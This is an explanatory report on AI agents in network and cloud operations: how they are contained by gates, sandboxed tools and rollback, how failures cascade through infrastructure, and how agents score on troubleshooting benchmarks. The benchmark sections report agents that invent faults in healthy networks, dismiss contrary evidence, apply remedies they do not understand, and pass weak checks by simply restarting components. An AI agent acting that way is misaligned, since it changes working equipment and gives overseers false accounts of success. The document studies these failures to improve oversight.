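# AI agents in network and infrastructure operations: how their failures can spread into live services, and how they are contained

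## What operations agents are and how they reach live equipment

An operations agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that reads operational data, plans steps and uses tools to inspect or change a network or other infrastructure. Telecom operators and cloud providers already let such agents diagnose faults and, within limits, repair them. Power and water utilities mostly keep language models in their office systems, away from the machinery.

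An agent that can only read may waste an engineer's time with a wrong answer, but one that can rewrite a router's configuration may cut off customers. The harm may also spread through a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part makes the loss of others more likely. Operators therefore set policy constraints, which are written rules about which actions an agent may take, on what equipment, how often and with whose approval. Software outside the model enforces these rules.

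### The network operations centre

A telecom operator runs its network from a network operations centre, where staff watch and adjust equipment remotely. The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, an industry association that writes standards for telecom operations, counts every production task that needs no site visit as operations-centre work. This includes analysis and prediction, devising and deciding on remedies, dispatching crews and operating equipment remotely. Tasks that need a visit, such as swapping a circuit board, are field work.

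Much of the work is repetitive. The Philippine operator Globe counted 63,054 faults in its radio network between January and October 2025, according to TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025), an assessment of how far Globe has automated its fault handling. About two thirds were failures of the external power supply, and another 13% were faulty transceivers, the parts that send and receive signals.

Globe's software groups related alarms, opens a ticket, works out which services the fault affects and issues a work order to a field crew. How much of the operations centre's further response is automated depends on the fault. When a cell stops working, a tool computes how neighbouring cells should change their radio settings to cover the gap, estimates the effect, applies the change and confirms that performance improved. When someone cuts a fibre, the software gives the distance to the break from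 both ends and suggests ways to recover, but a person must confirm the choice. When a security key is about to expire, the system only sends a notice.

### One incident, from alarm to repair

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on operations agents, uses an ordinary case from cloud operations in which a service starts to respond more slowly than its target allows soon after a routine software release. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a production system from Microsoft Azure's networking group that splits incident work among four specialised agents. Such a system would handle the slow service roughly as follows.

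When the monitoring system raises an alarm, an intake agent classifies the incident, judges its urgency, and retrieves the network map and the history of the affected part. It also decides whether the system may handle the incident or should pass it to an engineer.

The agent next queries the change records to see what went live recently and who owns the service. It then runs a few searches to distinguish between possible explanations, using logs (text records of software events), metrics (regular numerical measurements) and traces (the path of a single request through many services). If the slowdown began with the release and only the new version shows it, the release is the likely cause.

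A planning agent uses that diagnosis and a library of playbooks, which are written repair procedures, to draft a plan with explicit conditions for success and for giving up. Here the plan might be to switch off the new feature or send traffic elsewhere. Nothing in the live system has changed yet.

Before execution, the proposal must pass the gates, which are checks the agent cannot bypass. They test it against policy and against properties that must always hold, such as which systems may reach one another. An execution agent then obtains permission tokens and locks on the devices, records the devices' current state, and applies the actions one at a time, checking results in between. In the survey's version of the case, the change goes first to a small group, the canary, and spreads only if that group stays healthy.

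Finally, a verification agent runs health checks, compares the results with what the plan predicted, and keeps monitoring for a set period in case the problem returns. If the checks fail, it triggers a rollback to the recorded state.

Bilal and colleagues sort an agent's tools by what they can do. Read tools fetch evidence, propose tools draft a plan or a configuration change, and execute tools apply it. The step from proposing to executing matters most for safety, because a bad draft does no harm until other software carries it out.

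A model can operate a router indirectly. In Malik's design, it sends a structured request to a "skill", a packaged operation with defined inputs and outputs and a stated minimum permission. The skill runs in a sandbox that can reach only the equipment an authorisation system has granted it access to. The design borrows from the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. TM Forum (2026) has added support for the same protocol to its reference architecture for operators' software, along with control points that enforce guardrails on agents. This kind of arrangement makes containment possible in principle because software can refuse a request, but it gives no protection if the agent also has a general-purpose login to the same device.

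### The control loop

The incident follows a pattern much older than language models. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) traces it to autonomic computing, Kephart and Chess's programme for systems that configure, heal, optimise and protect themselves. The standard template for these systems is the MAPE-K loop, which monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a shared store of knowledge. Telecom engineers adopted the idea for networks, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, later standardised an architecture for autonomic agents. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Network Operations* (Rokui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the IETF, describes AI agents as a more capable version of the same model. Engineers call the loop closed when it runs without a person approving each action.

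Bilal and colleagues write the loop as a control problem:

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ),  oₜ ~ O(oₜ | xₜ),  aₜ ∈ Aₖ

Here xₜ is the true state of the network at time t, and aₜ is the action taken. In the first expression, the next state depends on xₜ, aₜ and some chance. In the second, the agent sees only oₜ, the readings its tools return, which reflect the true state imperfectly. Aₖ is what the agent's autonomy level k permits: its read tools, write tools and gates.

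The paper acknowledges that the notation proves nothing about any real system, but the notation does distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent can reason badly from accurate readings, or it can reason well from readings that are wrong or incomplete because a log is missing or a network map is out of date. A better model does not fix the second problem. Limits on Aₖ apply in both cases.

### What a language model adds to a script

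Network automation long predates these agents. Engineers first logged in to devices and typed commands, then put the commands into scripts, then built systems that run a preset response when a specified condition occurs. These rule-based systems handle only the failures their designers foresaw. Belter and Głąbowski observe that people had designed the reasoning behind every such procedure, however elaborate.

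A language model can work on a case for which nobody wrote a rule. Much of what an engineer needs to know during an incident is written in manuals, work orders and handover notes. A model can read these alongside the measurements and assemble a plan from whatever tools are available. Malik's planning agent searches a registry for skills whose descriptions fit an unfamiliar situation. The same system flags incidents that differ sharply from known patterns and brings in a person, so its design relies on this flexibility only to a limited extent.

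Agents are less predictable than fixed scripts. A script normally does the same thing each time it gets the same input, and engineers can test it on that basis. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains that developers of language models usually build some randomness into the output, so the same prompt can produce different answers. (CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries.) Malik considers such variation fundamentally at odds with what safety-critical operations need. The Azure system restricts the model's output to fixed formats, requires several runs to agree on critical decisions, and puts every plan through conventional, deterministic checks. The deterministic checks probably deserve the most trust, since several runs of one model can make the same mistake.

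Not every diagnosis needs a language model. If engineers know how faults travel between components, they can use a graph of those dependencies to find the cause with less computation and see how the conclusion was reached. Bilal and colleagues suggest having the language model query such a graph rather than replace it.

### What the agent can touch

Engineers divide a network into planes. The data plane carries customers' traffic. The control plane decides where that traffic goes, through routing protocols or a central controller. The management plane consists of the connections and interfaces through which people and software configure and repair the equipment, and an operations agent does most of its work there. Its changes still reach customers, because a new setting alters what the control plane computes, and that changes where traffic goes in the data plane. Software-defined networking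 moves routing decisions from individual devices into logically centralized software, so a single instruction to a controller can affect many devices.

Another boundary runs between information technology (IT), which handles data, and operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as power, water or rail. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners uses the Purdue model, a long-established way of layering industrial systems:

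- Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators that touch the physical process.
- Level 1 holds local controllers, which regulate a single process or production line automatically.
- Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and screens through which operators oversee that process.
- Level 3 holds supervision for a whole site, including the databases that store its operating history.
- Levels 4 and 5 hold business and corporate networks.

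According to the guidance, machine learning at Levels 0 to 3 typically means predictive models, such as those that detect unusual behavior in a pump. Language models typically sit at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels. An agent there would have to cross several layers to move a valve. Agents in telecom and cloud networks are closer to live equipment, because the routers and servers that provide the service are themselves IT, and an agent with access to the management plane can already change them.

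### Scales of autonomy

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that runs from advising a person to acting alone. Three such scales recur in this field. The table lists the steps of each from lowest to highest, but steps in the same row are not equivalent.

| TM Forum: the network | Bilal and colleagues: the agent's authority | Malik: the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, manual: the system helps with monitoring, people do the rest | Copilot: searches and summarises, read-only | Level 0, advisory: the agent suggests, a person executes |
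| Level 1, assisted: the system runs repetitive subtasks set up in advance | Analyst: runs queries and diagnoses causes | Level 1, supervised: the agent executes after a person approves |
| Level 2, partial: closed loops for certain units, under fixed rules | Planner–executor: drafts changes and executes only approved safe ones | Level 2, monitored: the agent executes, a person reviews afterwards |
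| Level 3, conditional: closed loops in certain domains, under adjustable policies | Closed-loop controller: acts continuously within a narrow range | Level 3, autonomous: no person involved, for approved kinds of incident |
| Level 4, high: the system analyses and decides across domains | | Level 4, self-improving: the agent refines its own procedures |
| Level 5, full: closed loops across all services and the whole lifecycle | | |

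The scales introduce automation in opposite orders. TM Forum's scale automates execution before decisions, so at Level 2 the system executes while people still make every decision. Agents built on language models start with deciding what to do. At Malik's Level 0, the agent already does this, and a person carries out the action. The level numbers don't correspond either, so a "Level 4" claim means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

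Even at TM Forum's Level 4, people help set the goals, and the association's target for fault management still requires manual review of certain repairs.

### Deployment in late 2026

TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that in November 2026 TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, counted 53 Level 4 certifications across 20 service providers, up from 15 across six. Asian operators earned 87% of them.

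These certificates cover particular tasks rather than whole networks. Viettel, in Vietnam, holds them for radio coverage and energy use, and aims to bring its entire network to Level 4 by 2030, according to VietnamPlus' *Viettel ranks among world leaders in network operations automation capabilities* (2026). According to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026), Malaysia's DNB obtained validation for three of the five categories of radio fault, which by its own count make up 98% of daily incidents. It keeps human supervision. Nobody can yet certify Level 5 because it has no established assessment standard.

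Companies as a whole are at lower levels, and the measurements disagree. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks, says TM Forum* (2026) reports both that survey and an Accenture study that placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum found its own assessment tool too subjective and has since worked with a Chinese research academy on tests that use operating data from live networks. China Unicom (2026) announced the first commercial result from these tests for a core network, a score of 3.8 for fault management.

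A Level 4 certificate also does not show that a language model made the decisions, since other kinds of software can close a loop. There is less published evidence for agents built on language models. Bilal and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, found 13 operational systems that researchers had evaluated. Eight only read and diagnosed. The other five could propose changes or execute them within bounds, and none showed broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Companies may also run systems they have not published. Malik reports that the Azure system resolves most incidents in its supported categories without human involvement, though Malik is one of Microsoft's own engineers.

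## How a local failure spreads through an infrastructure network

Small faults caused large network outages long before anyone connected an AI agent to a network. When one part fails, its load may shift to other parts and overload them. A network may stop working because another network it depends on has failed. A fault may set off a flood of messages, or a faulty update may reach many devices at once. An agent's mistake can spread in the same four ways, which are easier to understand first without an agent involved.

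### Load that shifts to the surviving parts

When a power line or a data link fails, its load moves to other routes. Customers may notice nothing if those routes have room, but otherwise those routes fail too and their load moves on again.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), gave this process a simple mathematical form. Spare capacity costs money, so they assumed that each part of a network can carry its normal load plus a fixed margin:

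C = (1 + a)L

Here L is the load on a part when the whole network is working, C is the most load that part can carry, and a is its spare capacity as a share of L. To simulate a cascade, a researcher removes one part, recalculates the load on the others, removes any that are now overloaded, and repeats the last two steps until nothing more fails.

Take five identical lines that together carry 400 units. Each carries 80 and can carry 105, so a is about 0.31.

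| Lines in service | Load on each line | Capacity of each line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 105 | All hold |
| 4 | 100 | 105 | All hold |
| 3 | 133 | 105 | All fail |

The first loss uses up most of the margin, and the second causes the whole group to fail. In general, n identical lines, each with margin a, can survive k losses only if n/(n − k) is no greater than 1 + a. To survive two losses, each of the five lines would need a margin of 67%, more than twice its current margin.

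Grid planners guard against such failures with the N-1 rule, which requires a system to keep working after losing any one main component. The five-line system passes this test. But suppose one line has already failed, and an engineer looking for the fault takes a healthy line out of service to test it. Normally this would do no harm, because the other four lines would carry 100 units each. But now it is the second loss, which the N-1 rule does not cover, and the remaining three lines fail.

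The danger is easy to miss because all four remaining lines are within their limits before the engineer acts. After a first loss, grid operators therefore try to restore the margin by cutting or rerouting load before they take anything else out of service.

Real networks spread load less evenly than this example. Motter and Lai found that where a few nodes carry much more load than the rest, losing one of them can bring down a large part of the network. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the capacity rule to lines, each with 50% to spare, and gives an example in which the overloads appear far from the first failure. An engineer who checks only the neighbouring lines before switching one off could therefore miss the line that will fail.

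Traffic redirected from failed servers can also overload the working ones. When some of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding on 12 November 2026, the company's systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which spread the disruption, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

### Dependence between networks

Power stations rely on communications equipment, which itself needs electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which one power station fails and the servers it supplies lose power. Other stations controlled by those servers then shut down, cutting power to more servers, until more than half of the system is blacked out.

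Buldyrev and colleagues had introduced the underlying model in an earlier paper with the same title, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010. It has two networks, A and B, and pairs each node in A with one in B. Neither node of a pair can work without the other. A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random.
2. Any nodes in A that have lost their connection to A's largest remaining group fail as well.
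3. The partners of all these nodes fail in B.
4. This breaks up B, and any nodes outside B's largest remaining group also fail.
5. Their partners in A fail, and the process repeats until it causes no new failures.

For very large, randomly wired networks, the final damage follows from a short equation. Let p be the fraction of A's nodes that survive the first step, and P the fraction still working at the end. If each node has four connections on average, then:

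- for a single network, P = p(1 − e^(−4P));
- for two interdependent networks, P = p(1 − e^(−4P))².

The square appears because a node must now belong to the surviving group in both networks. A single network's working core shrinks gradually and disappears only when three quarters of the network's nodes have failed. The interdependent pair collapses when only about 39% of A's nodes have failed. Just before that point, around 31% of the nodes still work, and slightly more damage leaves none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, also describes gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones. An operator who watches the number of working nodes may therefore get little warning.

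Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected nodes, which helps a single network survive random failures, can make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to them. These nodes help a single network because a random failure will probably miss them. But when two networks depend on each other, a well-connected node may be paired with a poorly connected node in the other network that fails easily, and when that node fails, both stop working.

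The model is an extreme case, since real sites often have batteries or can run for a while without instructions. Both weaken the dependence between the networks and can make the collapse less abrupt.

### What maps of connections leave out

Power engineers object that models based only on topology (which parts connect to which) predict the behaviour of real grids poorly. Motter and Lai's model, for example, sends everything along the shortest path. This approximates many data networks reasonably well, because their routing software chooses the path with the lowest total link weight. But electricity divides among all available paths, and more flows where the impedance, or opposition to alternating current, is lower.

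Flow-based models calculate how load is divided among routes. For example, *Cascading failures in spatially-embedded random networks* (2013) uses the capacity rule C = (1 + a)L, where C is a node's capacity, L is its initial load and a is its fractional spare capacity, but spreads the flow over many routes.

The difference can change the outcome of the five-line example. Suppose one line has a lower impedance and carries 10% more than each of the others. After one ordinary line is lost, the remaining ordinary lines carry about 98 units each, but the low-impedance line carries 107, above its capacity of 105. It fails, and the last three lines cannot carry the load. This system therefore fails the N-1 test, even though a map of its connections would look the same as in the original example.

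More detailed models also include voltage and the settings at which protective equipment disconnects, but they need far more data, and an incorrect setting in the model can hide a real weakness. Topological models help explain why a collapse can be sudden, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to switch off a particular line.

### Floods of messages and retries

Shifting load moves existing work around. In a flood, the failure creates new work.

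Suppose a service receives 900 requests a second and a fault cuts its capacity to 800. In the first second 100 requests fail, and the customers' software automatically sends them again. The service now receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 fail. By the tenth second it is receiving 1,800 requests a second, twice the real demand. If rejecting a request takes computing power, the service completes fewer requests as the retries increase.

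Network equipment can flood a network even without customer traffic. Routers send messages to find one another and set up connections, and some of these messages go to many devices at once. If the network contains a loop, copies of them may keep circulating. Restarting or adding a device can trigger a burst of these messages, so a repair may start a flood.

### One update on many devices

The failures described so far spread from one part to the next through a connection. But a faulty update can disable devices that are not connected to each other, because a central system sends them all the same software or setting. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

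The N-1 rule gives little protection if the same faulty software controls all five lines in the earlier example, because the system may lose all five at once. Similarly, a backup router doesn't help if it received the same faulty update as the main one.

Operators usually limit this risk by rolling out changes in stages, starting with a canary group. But a lack of problems in that group is weak evidence that a change is safe when the defect appears only under rare conditions. The router model linked to the US air traffic failure of November 2026 had been installed at least 68 times before without problems, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

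### The US air traffic failure of 13 November 2026

The contractor L3Harris owns and operates the telecommunications network that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for air traffic control. In 2026 it was replacing copper lines with fibre and installing new routers from Juniper, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). These routers let the older sections of the network communicate with the newer ones. L3Harris told lawmakers it had installed 400 upgraded routers, of which 69 were operational, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The full programme covers more than 3,600.

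On 21 October a technician tried and failed to install one of the routers at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on Friday, 13 November. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later testified that a fault in the main fibre line, which the technician did not know about, prevented the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician forced the installation through, and a flood of signalling spread from a backup copper line across the network.

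Equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, then began to flood the network too, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. L3Harris had replaced equipment at the site about three weeks earlier.

The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a low rate that still overwhelmed Cisco routers that had been in service for 25 years. Radio and radar signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Controllers reported trouble on both their primary and backup lines, so the backup was not an independent route. The instability also reached several facilities that handle aircraft closer to airports.

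The trouble began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time. The FAA halted departures nationwide at 3:54 p.m. and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA issued the order, according to AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*, and all landed safely.

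Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, including 9,082 by major airlines, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Not all of those cancellations resulted directly from the ground stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that cancellations passed 18,000 over three days and that the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers.

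It took hours to find the source. An FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, which stabilised the network. The FAA disabled the broadcasting function on the routers at those sites and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. It later paused installation of the Juniper routers, switched off those already in place and went back to the old Cisco equipment, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026).

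In early December the parties still disagreed about the cause:

- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre.
- HPE maintained that its router worked as the installer had configured it.
- Cisco, in a review of the incident, found that L3Harris had put routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, although they were better suited to its centre. It added that L3Harris's slow detection of the problem had prolonged the disruption.
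- Bedford blamed a bad installation on a faulty fibre line.
- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy considered the router itself sound and blamed L3Harris for a configuration that sent data around in a loop.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The faulty fibre may have started the flood, and the router's settings and position may have let it spread. Bedford's account comes from a preliminary analysis, and each company has an interest in placing the fault elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy asked the department's inspector general on 2 December to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it. Duffy also accused L3Harris of withholding its network logs. The company said FAA officials had full access to the logs and had begun reviewing them on 14 November.

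Investigators have not attributed the failure to AI. The day after it happened, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", IBTimes UK reported. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin later suggested that AI was probably behind that month's run of outages, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). Mullin was repeating the opinion of an unnamed person in the technology industry, which is much weaker evidence than the investigators' findings.

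KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that Duffy, asked why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon, said the department had expected a site so remote to have little or no effect on national airspace. Officials had misjudged the work's blast radius, the industry's term for the devices, services and customers that one action can harm. They had considered the router's location, but its effect depended on which other devices its messages could reach.

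### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in some areas of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. In their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), they concluded that several weaknesses in voltage control had combined, with no single root cause, and that automatic disconnections had helped the failure spread.

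Grid operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines tend to raise it. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high.

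In the half hour before the blackout, operators noticed two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung repeatedly up and down. They reduced exports and reconnected lines inside Spain, which calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the panel's own briefing give the following sequence:

- **From 12:32:00:** Voltage rose quickly. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and some smaller plants reduced output or disconnected.
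- **12:32:57:** A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
- **12:33:16:** Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
- **12:33:17–12:33:18:** A further 928 MW disconnected across several provinces.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, meaning that their generators no longer kept the same rhythm as those elsewhere.
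- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France disconnected.
- **12:33:24:** The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected.

Protective equipment disconnects a plant when high voltage could damage it. That may save the plant, but in this case each disconnection also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and triggered the next disconnection. Overload spreads in the five-line example because the surviving parts have to carry more, whereas this failure spread because the grid was losing the equipment that held its voltage down.

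Some protection systems acted too early. The panel found settings below the required limits, and some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation (2026) counts at least ten disconnections that broke the applicable rules.

Many renewable plants connect to the grid through shared collector substations, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, so one disconnection could remove several plants. Fast voltage changes on the 400-kilovolt (kV) side caused excessive voltage on the 220 kV side, which triggered the protection. Among the early losses, 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units reduced their output or disconnected for unknown reasons, according to Power Magazine.

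Even correct settings would have left little margin between the grid's permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on and off by hand and had disconnected some when voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

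The emergency systems in both countries worked as designed, disconnecting customers to bring demand back into line with supply. That is the right response when generation falls short, but it does not correct excessive voltage. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

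According to Digital Substation, coordination calculations on the morning of the blackout found the system secure under the N-1 rule. The rule tests the loss of one component at a time, but in Spain a single rise in voltage could disconnect many plants together, including small rooftop systems that grid operators could not see or control. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the accumulated circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The operator's own voltage control was among the matters under investigation, so its conclusion does not show that the blackout was unavoidable.

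The blackout also disrupted telecommunications and railways. Voice communications failed at some local grid companies and power plants, which delayed the return of electricity. The panel recommended that grid operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not rely on the public telephone network.

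## How well AI agents diagnose and repair faults

In recent tests on live systems, the best agents repair more than half of faults that occur one at a time, but they do far worse when several overlap. Almost nobody has tested whether agents can recover from their own bad changes.

### What researchers have tested

For their survey, Bilal and colleagues searched academic databases, publishers' sites and standards bodies, found 4,886 records and kept 185 as evidence. Only 28 directly evaluate a language-model component on operations work. Another 95 concern network and cloud techniques such as configuration checking, 53 come from other fields, and nine are standards or official guidance.

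The 28 consist of 13 operational systems, eight benchmarks, four general frameworks or models, and three safety evaluations. Of the five systems that can propose or make changes, researchers tested four only in controlled settings such as a sandbox. None of the evaluations of the 13 systems covers the whole process of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back. A system's diagnoses can therefore be well supported even when there is no evidence about what happens after a wrong repair.

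The exact counts depend on the authors' judgement, since no second reviewer screened the records independently. But another survey found a similar pattern. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 systems based on what each had done in tests rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two could make changes. One of those two had been evaluated in a user study and the other in trials on test systems. Neither had a controlled comparison in production, the only kind of evidence Zhao, Qian and colleagues accept as showing that a system improves outcomes.

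### Reading the evidence

An agent must first notice that something is wrong. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues tested this in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (December 2025). They built software copies of networks, introduced faults such as failed links and routing errors, and gave agents the usual diagnostic tools. They reported that GPT-5 detected a problem in 89% of incidents.

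Those incidents all involved real faults, but operators also receive complaints about networks that are working properly. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) includes 72 such cases. In one, the ticket requests a fix for a gateway that reportedly drops out for a few seconds at random. The gateway is stable, so the correct answer is that nothing is wrong.

In these August 2026 tests, Claude Code diagnosed a fault in 11% of the healthy networks, and SADE, an agent built for network troubleshooting, did so in 24%. The agents tended to keep probing until they found a harmless condition to blame. Vague tickets made them less accurate, but tickets that confidently stated something wrong did little to reduce accuracy if they gave checkable details. An agent with write access may act on a false diagnosis and change a healthy device.

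Background noise also misleads agents. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on cloud applications and added brief disturbances unrelated to the main fault in half of the runs. Every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly with the noise. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 73% to 63% in the May 2026 results. Agents usually pursued the first plausible anomaly, and some dismissed evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit their explanation.

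### Finding the cause

Finding the source of a fault is harder than noticing it. In the December 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 identified the faulty component in 69% of incidents and the underlying cause in 55%. It located 97% of link failures but only 58% of problems caused by competition for capacity, for which it often gave a vague answer such as "transient congestion". Detection accuracy held steady in larger networks, but accuracy in locating and explaining faults declined.

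Those scores are a year old, and agents have improved. By August 2026, Tseng and colleagues found that all three agents they tested scored close to the maximum when a real fault existed and the ticket described it accurately. Wang and colleagues also cite some evidence from production, where a system at Alibaba Cloud identified the faulty device with 95.5% accuracy across 357 incidents.

Cloud applications remain harder for agents. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether an agent can use the saved records of an incident to name the components that caused it. In one of the 59 tasks, users cannot reach a shop's website because a network policy blocks all the ports on its front end. The alerts and request traces lead to the front end, and the configuration files contain the policy, which the agent must name as the cause.

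An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes, so naming the policy and one service that wasn't a cause would score 0.5. This penalises agents that list every suspicious component. An engineer might want that penalty, since each wrong name could lead to an unnecessary repair. The best score was 47% at launch in May 2026. By 28 November, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 56.2%, according to the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

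A correct answer may also rest on poor evidence. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites the Cloud-OpsBench benchmark, where root-cause accuracy was 0.76 but the score for backing the diagnosis with evidence was 0.38. An engineer who has to approve a repair needs that evidence to check the agent's reasoning.

### Choosing a repair

Knowing the cause of a fault helps an agent choose a repair, but the agent can still choose badly. In tests by Clark and colleagues, agents successfully repaired 68% to 89% of the faults they diagnosed correctly, depending on the agent. On R2Act, a July 2026 benchmark that Fu and colleagues describe, agents chose an invalid recovery action for 40% to 62% of the incidents they diagnosed correctly.

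Agents also repair faults they have misdiagnosed. In the SREGym tests, they did so in 22% to 62% of misdiagnosed cases. Sometimes the agent saw that the problem persisted and tried again with a better explanation. In other cases it recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the cause.

A remedy that relieves the symptoms without fixing the cause may not last. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new release of a payment service that stores data in memory and never clears it. As memory fills up, payments slow down and retries add to the load. Restarting the service empties the memory and payments speed up, but the memory will fill up again. Only removing the faulty release fixes the cause. An agent that checks response times just after the restart would wrongly conclude that it had succeeded.

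### Carrying out a repair

Benchmarks on live test systems let an agent change the system and then check the result. Most of them use Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run and restart the programs behind an online service. Their scores are not directly comparable, partly because they accept different things as a repair:

| Benchmark | When a repair passes |
|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is running afterwards |
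| ITBench | The alert has cleared |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | The service performs normally under traffic, the repair lasts, and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope |

A weak test can count a bad repair as a success. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that only restarts components repeatedly could pass eight of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the fault.

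Even so, progress has been fast. In the first published results from *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios. In May 2026, Clark and colleagues reported that Stratus, an agent designed for this work, repaired 83% of 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, under stricter checks. It got both diagnosis and repair right in 64%. Across all 90 SREGym problems, its repair rate was 79%.

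Incident-Arena (October 2026) has the newest scores and the most demanding checks. One of its 20 tasks uses an open-source business management application with two planted faults, one in the database's connection limit and one in the settings of the background job queue. The trouble appears only under load. The agent can read metrics and logs, has narrow permissions, and gets one hour.

When the agent finishes, the application must handle three more minutes of traffic with acceptable speed and few errors. The benchmark software then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. The agent fails the task if it fails any of these checks. On this task, agents completed most of the required actions but passed only 30% of 150 trials.

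The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its trials across all tasks. Averaged over reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. For the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

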